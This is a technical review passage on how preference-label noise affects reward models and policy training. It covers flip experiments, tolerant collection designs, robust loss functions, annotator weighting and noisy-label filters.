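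The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two test sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Ratings replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

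At 25% noise, the RM-Bench score was unchanged, but the RewardBench score fell by four points. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings up or down by one level instead of adding random noise, RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and the highest came from moving every rating. The four-point drop is about as large as that range, so there is only weak evidence either way on whether 25% noise does harm.

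Moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. These shifts had little effect, which suggests that the reward model depends much more on the direction of a preference than on its exact strength.

### Flips on top of existing errors

Shen, Wu and Afsharrad and their colleagues all added noise to labels that were partly wrong already. If a share e of the labels is wrong and an experimenter flips a random share f, the new share of wrong labels is

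e · (1 − f) + f · (1 − e).

If 25% of the labels are wrong at the start and 30% of all labels are then flipped at random, the share of wrong labels becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.40. The first term counts the wrong labels that were not flipped, and the second counts the right labels that became wrong. A reward model that keeps its accuracy in this test therefore does so with 40% of its training labels wrong.

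A starting error rate of 25% is a reasonable guess for HH-RLHF. Wu cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators, which implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups err independently and equally often on every pair. The 50 participants in Wu's own experiment agreed with the recorded labels even less, 56.1% of the time. If some of the disagreement reflects taste rather than error, the starting rate is lower.

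The formula can also be written in terms of how far labels are from pure guessing:

1 − 2 · (total noise rate) = (1 − 2e) · (1 − 2f).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Errors already in the labels had removed half of the signal, and the added flips removed 60% of the rest. An experiment with added flips measures only this second loss. It can show that flipping 30% of the labels does little harm, but not how much better the reward model would have been with no errors.

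### Policies trained on noisy labels

Gao and colleagues computed the labels with an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as correct, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. The policy was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, which summarized Reddit posts in one task and replied in conversations in another. For each prompt they sampled eight answers from the starting model, split them into four random pairs, and labelled the pairs with constant-flip, logistic or Gaussian noise. The logistic noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in gold scores divided by a temperature γ (the reciprocal of β). The Gaussian noise is Thurstone's version, which adds a normally distributed error to each gold score.

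They then trained the policy with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's answer above the starting model's.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop mentioned in the paper's abstract applies only to this high range. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, it won less than half the time, so training made the policy worse than leaving it untrained.

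The acceleration is what one would expect from the earlier formula for the number of labels needed. On near-ties, going from 10% to 20% flipped labels multiplies that number by 1.8, and going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. At 50%, no number of labels is enough. With a fixed set of pairs, the policy can tolerate the information lost to the first increases in noise, but not the larger losses that follow.

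Gao and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) both find little harm from noise up to about 30%, but they measure noise on different scales. Gao and colleagues count all wrong labels, while Shen and colleagues count only the noise they add. If a quarter of the original HH-RLHF labels were wrong, 30% in Shen and colleagues' test would correspond to 40% in Gao and colleagues', where the win rate was beginning to fall steeply. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that policies are more fragile than reward models.

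### Did all three kinds of noise do equal harm?

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between constant flips, logistic noise and Gaussian noise at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. The similar results for logistic and Gaussian noise are easy to explain, because the two produce almost the same error curve when matched for noise rate. But if most of their errors are on near-ties, where a wrong choice loses little quality, it is surprising that constant flips were no worse.

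The temperatures give part of the answer. To reach a high noise rate on a fixed set of pairs, the researchers had to make the simulated judge so unreliable that it also erred on pairs with a clear winner. In the summary task, the temperatures they used are almost exactly those one would expect if the gaps in gold score followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 2.15. On that assumption, we can calculate which rate of constant flips would lose as much quality per label. For Gaussian noise at rate e it is

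(1 − cos(π · e)) / 2,

and logistic noise gives nearly the same values.

| Noise rate | Temperature | Logistic error rate at a gap of 4 | Constant-flip rate with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Less than 0.01% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.75 | 9% | 21% |
| 40% | 3.9 | 26% | 35% |
| 45% | 8.0 | 38% | 42% |

A gap of 4 is wider than about 94% of the gaps in the summary task. At a noise rate of 10%, the logistic judge practically never misranks a pair that far apart, while constant flips reverse 10% of such pairs. At 45%, the two types of noise are nearly alike. The types therefore differ most at low rates, where no type of noise did much harm, and least at high rates, where noise did the most harm.

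These temperatures are also high compared with the temperature of 1 that Gao and colleagues use in the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how confident a person would be in a preference. A temperature of 1 corresponds to a noise rate of about 21% on summaries and 29% on conversations. A judge with a 40% noise rate would have a temperature roughly two and a half to four times as high.

The types of noise were also more alike because both answers in each pair came from the same model, so few pairs had a very wide gap in quality. A dataset that paired strong answers with terrible ones would contain more comparisons where a logistic judge rarely errs but flips at a constant rate do real damage.

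Even so, the table implies some difference. At a 40% noise rate, logistic errors should do as much harm as flips at 35%, and the difference between flip rates of 35% and 40% might change the win rate by 5 to 15 points. Gao and colleagues ran each condition 5 to 10 times and plotted 95% confidence intervals, so they probably would have noticed a difference near the top of that range but could have missed one near the bottom. A finding of no significant difference is also weaker than a finding of equal harm, especially if each noise rate is judged separately.

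The choice of measure may matter most. A win rate counts an answer as a win or a loss, however large the difference in quality. A policy that often picks the slightly worse of two good answers can therefore lose as many comparisons as one that sometimes picks a terrible answer. Average gold scores would have been a more direct test of the argument that mistakes between nearly tied answers lose little quality.

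### Near-ties reversed on purpose

To find which errors do the most harm, Wu reversed chosen groups of labels instead of random ones. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the low-margin reversal changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the high-margin reversal.

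This result may not contradict the idea that errors on close pairs do little harm, because the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group. A judge who follows the Plackett-Luce model errs on at most half of the near-ties, so the labels on them are close to random and push the scores in both directions. If all the labels are wrong, they consistently push the scores toward the opposite preference. A fairer test would replace the labels on close pairs with coin tosses.

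*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found less tolerance for noise. As more preference labels were flipped, DPO and SimPO, two methods that train the policy directly, quickly became worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The decline was sharper on HH_Golden than on UltraFeedback, which the paper attributes to HH_Golden's larger gap between the two answers. That fits the prediction that random flips do more harm to pairs with a clear winner. But accuracy on HH_Golden was also much higher before the flips, so it could fall further before reaching chance.

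### Stronger regularisation and filtering by confidence

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to keep the policy from fitting wrong labels too closely. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not help, and under constant-flip and logistic noise it sometimes made the summaries worse. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly lowered the win rate. These results are not very surprising, because a stronger penalty limits how much the policy learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

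Filtering out low-confidence pairs worked better. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate confidence in the better answer of each pair, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gold-score gap of at least 1.4, discarded more than half of the pairs but improved the win rate at every noise rate under logistic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse.

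With the bell curve of gaps from the summary task, filtering at 0.8 would cut a 20% logistic noise rate to about 7%. Under constant flips, the same filter leaves the noise rate unchanged, and it did not help. Since the filter keeps the same pairs under both types of noise, its benefit probably came from removing errors rather than from widening the gaps. This is evidence that the type of noise matters, because it determines whether filtering works. It also suggests that near-tie errors do harm, at least as measured by win rate, since removing them helped despite the loss of half the data.

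The filter's practical weakness is that it uses the gold reward model, and anyone who had that model could correct the wrong labels instead. A developer without it would have to estimate the gaps from the noisy labels, and the experiment doesn't show how well filtering works with such estimates.

### Why accuracy can hold while the policy suffers

A reward model's accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs that it ranks correctly, but a policy searches for the answers with the highest scores. To see how the two are related, suppose that the quality and the score of an answer follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, and that a system keeps the best-scoring of many answers. The reward model's accuracy a is then

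a = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π,

and the system gets a fraction ρ of the improvement that perfect scores would give.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 80% | 81% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 55% | 16% |

The improvement depends roughly on how far the accuracy is above 50%, so a fall from 70% to 65% loses nearly a quarter of the improvement.

Errors in the test labels make the fall look smaller still. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the reward model's errors are independent of them, the measured accuracy is

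½ + (1 − 2e) · (a − ½).

If 25% of test labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 65% of the time. If its true accuracy falls to 74%, its measured accuracy falls to 62%. A developer would see a loss of three points, while the improvement from choosing the best-scoring answer would shrink by about 15%.

This calculation assumes that the scores are equally unreliable for all kinds of answers, but optimising a policy for high scores can shift it towards the kinds that the reward model overrates. Wu found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. If length is a poor guide to quality, optimising for high scores will make answers longer without making them much better.

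To test the effect on chosen answers, Wu generated 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and judged the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Accuracy had also fallen to chance at 50%, so that result doesn't show the policy suffering while accuracy holds. Wu also notes that every reward model's top score rose when there were more answers to choose from. This must happen on average, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a rising score isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

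### Training too hard on a noisy reward

As a policy trains on a reward model, its true quality often rises for a while and then falls, even though its predicted reward keeps rising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied this over-optimisation with and without label noise in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the measure of true quality and trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its labels for 46,000 prompts. In the noisy version, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs.

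The test uses a 25% error rate because human annotators often disagree with each other at about that rate. But if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, 25% disagreement implies that each annotator is wrong only about 15% of the time. The test is therefore probably harsher than the human data that inspired it, at least in the number of errors.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

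- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, only because of one model that may be wrong. Ranking the answers by their lowest score puts the second ahead, 2.5 against 2. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean also puts the second ahead, because the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to 1, while the second answer's score stays at 2.5.

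When a system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the scores of five reward models prevented over-optimisation with clean labels but not when 25% of the labels were wrong. The other two methods of combining the models prevented it in both cases. With reward models of 44 million parameters, combining five improved final quality over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Label noise thus seems to make relying on a single reward model much riskier.

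Training the policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave similar but less complete results. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the starting model prevented it. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly lowered the policy's final quality.

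Methods that use the lowest score or the variance across the five models work only when the models disagree. Random mislabelling may affect each model slightly differently, especially since each trained on the same labels for five epochs, long enough to memorise some of them. If most annotators prefer a confident falsehood to a careful answer, all five models will probably learn the same mistake, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal it.

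## Collecting and training in ways that tolerate more errors

Researchers can make reward learning more tolerant of labeling errors by changing which pairs people see, which answers they may give, and how many people judge each pair. They can also change how training uses existing labels. Each method relies on an assumption about which errors people make, and some do harm when that assumption is wrong.

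### Choosing pairs that people can answer

To save labels, a learner should ask about pairs whose answers it can't predict. But an answer can be unpredictable either because the learner is uncertain about the person's preferences or because the person finds the options hard to choose between. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, does not distinguish between these two causes.

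Their example is a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. The ideal speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal picks the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could give one reliably.

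The rule scores a pair by

1 − (P_A² + P_B²),

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over everything the user might want. The score is highest when both are one half. They are also one half when A and B are the same clip, so a question that nobody can answer gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stops at some other pair first.

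They recommend choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the user's goal were known).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The average is the person's own uncertainty, which the learner calculates for each goal the person might have, using a model of how people judge, such as Bradley-Terry. A near-tie gets a low score because the person's uncertainty cancels almost all of the learner's.

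For example, suppose quality falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal, and β = 1. Volume removal gives the pair 4.9 and 5.1 the same score as the pair 2.5 and 7.5, because both pairs divide the range at 5.

| Speeds compared | Learner's uncertainty | Judge's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

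One answer about the widely spaced pair is worth about 100 answers about the close one.

In simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random pairs did, which suggests that volume removal had made the questions unusually hard. Fifteen people then answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

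Choosing questions by information gain depends on a good model of the judge. If the learner assumes a β that is too high, it will treat hard questions as easy ones. Fine distinctions also still take many comparisons. If earlier answers have narrowed the ideal speed to between 4 and 6, no pair has a gap above 2, and even a well-chosen pair gives only about 0.19 bits. The rule leaves close pairs until no easier pair is informative.

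Learners with neural reward models often approximate information gain by training several models and collecting comparisons for pairs on which their predictions differ. If three models all give the first option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, they agree that the pair is a near-tie, and a person's answer would not help distinguish between them. If they predict 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the answer would help show which model is right.

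Another approach is to ask only when the answer could affect a decision. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, choose the question whose answer should most improve the final recommendation. In one test, which involved finding the best ten of 400 university applicants, their method had found 69% of the top ten after 100 questions, compared with 49% for the best of three alternatives. The simulated answers were always correct, so the test doesn't measure tolerance of noise. Their measure of success may also work against such tolerance, because it counts how many of the true top ten are chosen. Confusing the tenth applicant with the eleventh therefore counts as a full miss, however similar the two are. A measure based on the quality of the chosen applicants would make it less useful to ask about that pair.

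### Letting people answer "about equal"

Some near-ties will reach the judge whatever rule selects the pairs. Bıyık and colleagues let people call such a pair "about equal", and extend the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person notices. With β = 1, the probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + q_B − q_A)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

and P(B) is the same as P(A) with the qualities swapped. At δ = 0 nobody answers "about equal" and the ordinary model returns. The table uses δ = 1, the value in their simulations. Its last column compares how precisely the same number of answers would measure the gap, and assumes that the learner knows δ.

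| Quality gap | Picks worse option, forced choice | Picks worse option, ties allowed | Answers "about equal" | Information about the gap, relative to forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 18% | 44% | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 12% | 4.7% | 22% | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 10% | 2.3 times |

Allowing ties more than halves the number of misrankings in every row. It helps most with measuring large gaps, where forced choices are nearly all the same, because someone who almost never answers "about equal" shows that the difference is obvious. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the option consistently reduced wrong answers. They didn't offer it in their study with people, some of whom might use it to avoid thinking.

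The benefit depends on how training handles ties. Kaufmann and colleagues discard them, although they note that ties could serve as evidence of small differences. Discarding ties also skews the remaining labels towards the better option. At a gap of 1, 81% of the remaining answers favour the better option, so a Bradley-Terry learner fits a gap of 1.4. At a gap of 0.5, it fits 0.73. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this exaggeration but shrinks the gaps somewhat.

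### Asking more than one person

If three people judge a pair independently and each errs with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³.

| Each person wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 22% | 12% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 45% | 43% |
| 60% | 65% |

Extra votes help least with near-ties, where errors are most common. They help more with moderately hard pairs, where a judge errs about 22% of the time and the expected loss per comparison is greatest. On pairs that mislead most people, such as a confident falsehood against a careful answer, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge.

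Someone with a fixed budget could instead use the three labels on three different pairs. By the earlier formula for flips on near-ties, a label with a 30% chance of being flipped is worth 0.16 of a clean one. Three such labels on separate pairs are together worth 0.48 of a clean label, while a majority vote of three on one pair is worth 0.32. If the reward model generalises well between pairs, labelling more pairs once is the better use of the money. Repeated labels are still needed to measure how noisy the judges are and to tell inconsistency from differences in taste.

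Much of the lost information comes from reducing three votes to one. Fang and colleagues train on the share of annotators who chose each answer, so a two-to-one vote becomes a label of 0.67. This also preserves some information about minority preferences. If 40% of people prefer B, the majority in a panel of three will favour B 35% of the time, and the majority in a large panel almost never will, but the average share of votes for B will be about 40% in both cases.

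### Ranking several options at once

A ranking of three equally good options carries about as much information as 2.3 separate comparisons, so it is worth asking for if it takes a person less than 2.3 times as long as one comparison and doesn't make them less careful. Longer lists are less likely to meet these conditions. Sorting five options by comparing two at a time can take seven comparisons, and a single mistake that puts the worst option first makes four of the ten implied pairs wrong.

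Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna to rank sets of three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on its task. They then trained reward models either on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking or on all the pairs it implies, and compared both methods with training on separately labelled pairs.

The best Plackett-Luce setting reached an average success rate of 86%. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length did as well as the other methods or better. This result is fairly weak, because the Plackett-Luce method had three chances to do well in each task and ordinary pairwise training had one. Training on the implied pairs was also competitive, and in one task neither way of using rankings had the highest success rate. The experiment didn't measure whether people tire of ranking, because a model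 did the ranking.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe theoretical work that is similarly divided. According to one analysis, longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed, but splitting them into pairs is faster to compute and did better in experiments. According to another, the Plackett-Luce model is less fragile than Bradley-Terry when people's preferences are almost certain, a case in which a small change to one probability can greatly change the others.

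### Correcting the loss for random flips

When the labels have already been collected, training can allow for errors by changing the loss. Write s for the score of the option that the label favours minus the score of the other, so that the ordinary loss is −ln σ(s). Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · ln σ(s) − ε · ln σ(−s).

In direct preference optimization, where s comes from the policy's own probabilities, this is called conservative DPO. The loss for one label is lowest at s = ln((1 − ε) / ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Pushing the two scores further apart than that raises the loss, which limits how strongly a network can memorise a wrong label.

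However, smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips. On average, it changes the fitted scores in the same way as flipping another fraction ε of the labels would. With 10% of labels flipped, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the ceiling on the fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.5.

Robust DPO reverses the sign of the second part and rescales the result:

loss = [−(1 − ε) · ln σ(s) + ε · ln σ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip with probability exactly ε on every pair, this loss has the same average as the ordinary loss would have on clean labels. If ℓ is the ordinary loss of the correct label and m is that of the reversed one, then before rescaling, a correct label contributes (1 − ε) · ℓ − ε · m and a flipped one contributes (1 − ε) · m − ε · ℓ. Weighting these by their probabilities, 1 − ε and ε, cancels the m terms and leaves (1 − 2ε) · ℓ. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ.

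A third option is the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues used, which puts the flips into the predicted probability:

loss = −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s)].

With enough labels and the right ε, both this loss and robust DPO recover the true gap, but a single label has a very different effect under each. The table shows how strongly one label changes the scores of two options when those scores already differ by 3 and ε is 0.1.

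| Loss | Label that agrees with the scores | Label that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Widens the gap, 0.05 | Narrows it, 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | Narrows it, 0.05 | Narrows it, 0.85 |
| Robust DPO | Widens it, 0.17 | Narrows it, 1.08 |
| Adjusted probability | Widens it, 0.04 | Narrows it, 0.26 |

Robust DPO gives a label that contradicts the model's prediction slightly more influence than ordinary training does, and offsets this by also giving more to every label that agrees. Unusual judgements therefore still affect the model, but training is less stable. The influence of agreeing labels never fades to zero, so a network that can memorise each pair can lower the loss without limit. At a flip rate of 10%, even with 20 labels on one pair with a clear winner, the loss has no minimum if two or fewer labels are wrong, which happens 68% of the time.

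The adjusted probability has the opposite weakness. At a score gap of 5, a label that contradicts the reward model has only about 5% of the influence it would have in ordinary training. That is good when the label is a slip, but a correct label that exposes a confident mistake in the reward model has just as little influence.

All three methods assume that labels flip at a constant rate, and the two that can recover the true gap need the right rate. That rate, ε, should be the error rate on pairs with an obvious winner, which a researcher can estimate by including some of these pairs in the labeling work. The overall error rate is too high because it includes errors on near-ties, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. If a judge makes only the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but the learner assumes 10% flips, Robust DPO turns a true gap of 1 into 1.3 and a gap of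 2 into 3.7, and at a gap of 3 the fitted value is infinite. This happens because the method removes, as random flips, errors that carry information about the size of the gap.

### Learning the strength of a preference

If a label came with a reliable sign of how strong the preference was, the learner would not have to infer that strength from how often annotators make errors. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank takes such signs from data like response times, and assumes only that they are reliable within a group of comparisons, such as those made by one annotator.

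The method sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, so the fastest answers come first. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model, which usually ranks options, to rank the comparisons themselves. The quality of a comparison is the winner's score minus the loser's. The method also adds an artificial entry with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. Every comparison should rank above this entry because a winner should outscore a loser.

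Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the model's current score gaps for them are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. With the extra entry, the exponentials are 5.47, 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The probability of the observed order is

(5.47 / 10.84) · (2.72 / 5.37) · (1.65 / 2.65) = 0.16,

and training adjusts the scores to raise it. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so labels with no strength signal can be mixed in.

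In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with the real response times recorded in the MultiPref dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked much better. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test set, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own strength ratings raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

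Preference strength may not explain all of the improvement. Even training on randomly ordered groups beat standard Bradley-Terry training on MultiPref's own test pairs, apparently because the ranking loss discourages memorisation. The random order didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement there is better evidence that strength matters. Agreement handles unusual judgements poorly, because a pair that splits the annotators gets a small gap whether they were unsure or had strong and opposite opinions.

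### Scores with a variance

A learner can try to separate those two cases by giving each answer a spread as well as an average score. Fang and colleagues do this with Thurstone's Gaussian model, using a separate mean and standard deviation for each answer.

Pairwise labels alone can't determine these means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether it is better than a low threshold and one for whether it is better than a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low threshold with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions about that answer vary more.

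They report better reward models and policies on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But the threshold labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how unpredictable those judges' scores are. People could supply the labels instead, at extra cost.

In *PEARL*, a robotics paper, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) matched clips from a new task to clips from an old one and transferred the old labels. Some of the transferred labels were wrong, so they used means and variances to cope with the errors. They report a large advantage over existing methods when human labels are scarce.

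A reward model that predicts a variance as well as a mean tolerates more labelling errors because it can fit a surprising label by raising the variance instead of changing the means. Suppose the model's mean for A is 3 above its mean for B, but the label favours B. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the loss is 6.6. Raising the standard deviation to 3 lowers the loss to 1.8 without changing either mean. This helps if the label was a mistake. But if the labeller was the only one to notice a dangerous error in A, the model treats the label as a difference of opinion and still gives A the higher mean. A policy trained only on the means will then learn to produce answers like A.

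### Weighting annotators by reliability

A learner can estimate how often each annotator makes errors instead of treating every label as equally likely to be wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* does this by alternating between two calculations. The first uses an estimate of each annotator's accuracy to compute the probability that each answer is better or that the pair is a tie. The second uses those probabilities to update the estimate of each annotator's accuracy. The estimates usually stabilize after a number of rounds.

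For example, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. Ignoring ties, and with no earlier reason to favour either answer, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 4,

so the careful annotator outvotes the other two. The method then trains with DPO and gives each pair a weight that depends on how far the reliable annotators agree. With its scaling constant set to 1, a pair on which five equally reliable annotators split three to two counts about 58% as much as one on which they all agree. The paper reports better results than standard methods on language-model benchmarks.

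Because the method assumes that every pair has one true preference, it can reverse the votes of people with unusual tastes. If an annotator agrees with the inferred truth only 20% of the time, the method treats their vote for A as evidence for B, with odds of four to one. This is right for someone who misread the instructions and answers backwards, but it misrepresents someone who consistently likes short answers when most annotators like long ones.

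Near-ties can also distort the estimate of an annotator's reliability. The method's model of an annotator doesn't account for the size of the gap between two unequal answers, so an annotator who happens to receive many close pairs will look less reliable than an equally good one who receives easy pairs. According to the paper, annotators who receive ambiguous comparisons aren't unfairly penalised, which should be true when the method identifies those pairs as ties. But the method removes every pair it identifies as a tie, so the policy never learns that those answers were about equally good.

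### What a filter throws away

Several methods remove suspicious labels altogether, usually by looking for those that contradict the reward model. RIME's filter does this in robot learning. To see the risk, suppose that 10% of all labels are random flips, and that 5% of pairs contain a rare fault, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer that looks helpful. The reward model hasn't learned to recognise the fault but ranks every other pair correctly. A filter that drops every contradicting label then has the following effect.

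| Labels, as a share of the total | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Kept | 85.5% | 0.5% |

The filter lowers the noise rate from 10% to 0.6%, but it removes every correct label about the rare fault and keeps only the wrong ones. About a third of the labels it drops are correct. A researcher who looks only at how well the reward model fits the remaining data would see no sign of a problem.

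A second person can label the dropped pairs, and the learner can restore only the labels that this person confirms. If the second label is also wrong 10% of the time, 81% of the restored labels will be correct, and they will include nine tenths of the correct labels about the rare fault. This takes 14 extra labels for every 100 in the dataset, far fewer than labelling everything twice.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, because a single model that filters its own data can reinforce its mistakes. Each model selects the 60% of pairs in a batch on which it has the lowest loss, and the next model trains on them. The models start from different random values and see the data in different orders, so they don't all make the same early mistakes. The method also gives the robot one to three expert demonstrations.

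They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it succeeded about 80% of the time using only those few demonstrations. Its success rate was higher than that of other methods given the same demonstrations, by nearly 40% at pressing a button, 60% at opening a drawer and 70% at hammering. It also did better at opening the drawer when the labels came from an image-reading model and up to 40% of them were wrong. The demonstrations are important because they show the robot correct behaviour that label errors can't affect.

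Keeping 60% of the labels suits a flip rate of 40%, since a perfect filter would then keep exactly the correct ones. At a flip rate of 20%, any filter that keeps 60% must discard at least a quarter of the correct labels. It will discard those with the highest loss, which are unusual judgements and near-ties. Even a correct label on a near-tie has a loss of about 0.69, so the filter leaves the models with mostly easy pairs. They may never learn to tell a good way of opening the drawer from a slightly better one, and a success rate wouldn't reveal this, because either way would open the drawer. Using three models doesn't protect a rare correct judgement if none of them has yet learned what the judge noticed.

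### A filter for noise that varies by example

TREND's fixed share is a crude setting, and constant-flip corrections assume the same error rate on every pair. Pan and colleagues assume instead that the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, so that a long or ambiguous answer may attract more errors. Their method, SelectiveRM, scores single answers and judges each label by comparing it with the model's predictions for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to match one collection of things to another. Training repeats four steps:

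1. A language model that stays fixed throughout training turns each prompt and answer into an embedding z.
2. The reward model predicts a score for each answer.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching label i to prediction j, which is ‖z_i − z_j‖² + loss(label i, prediction j). A match is cheap only if the two answers are similar and the prediction fits the label.
4. The program finds the cheapest way to match a chosen share κ of the labels, leaves the rest unmatched, and adjusts the reward model to lower the cost of the matches.

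Suppose a label calls an answer bad, but the reward model gives that answer and its neighbours a 90% chance of being good. Matching the label to the answer's own prediction carries a penalty of 2.3, the negative logarithm of 0.1. Matching it to a distant answer that the model also considers bad might carry a penalty of 4, mostly because of the distance. Both are far above the penalty of about 0.1 for ordinary labels, so this label will be among the first the program leaves out.

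In an artificial example, the method excluded all the wrong labels when κ was 0.6. Pan and colleagues also report that it significantly outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. They prove an upper limit on the reward model's error against the true preferences, and this limit is tighter when the noisiest labels are left out. But it covers only the answers that the method keeps, and the ones it drops are the most likely to include rare correct judgements.

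The embedding makes this risk worse for small but important differences. A medical answer with a wrong dose may have almost the same embedding as one with the right dose. If people correctly label the wrong answer bad but label similar answers good, the correct label will look like an error. If κ is too low, the program will also drop middling answers, whose labels have a moderately high cost whether they are good or bad.

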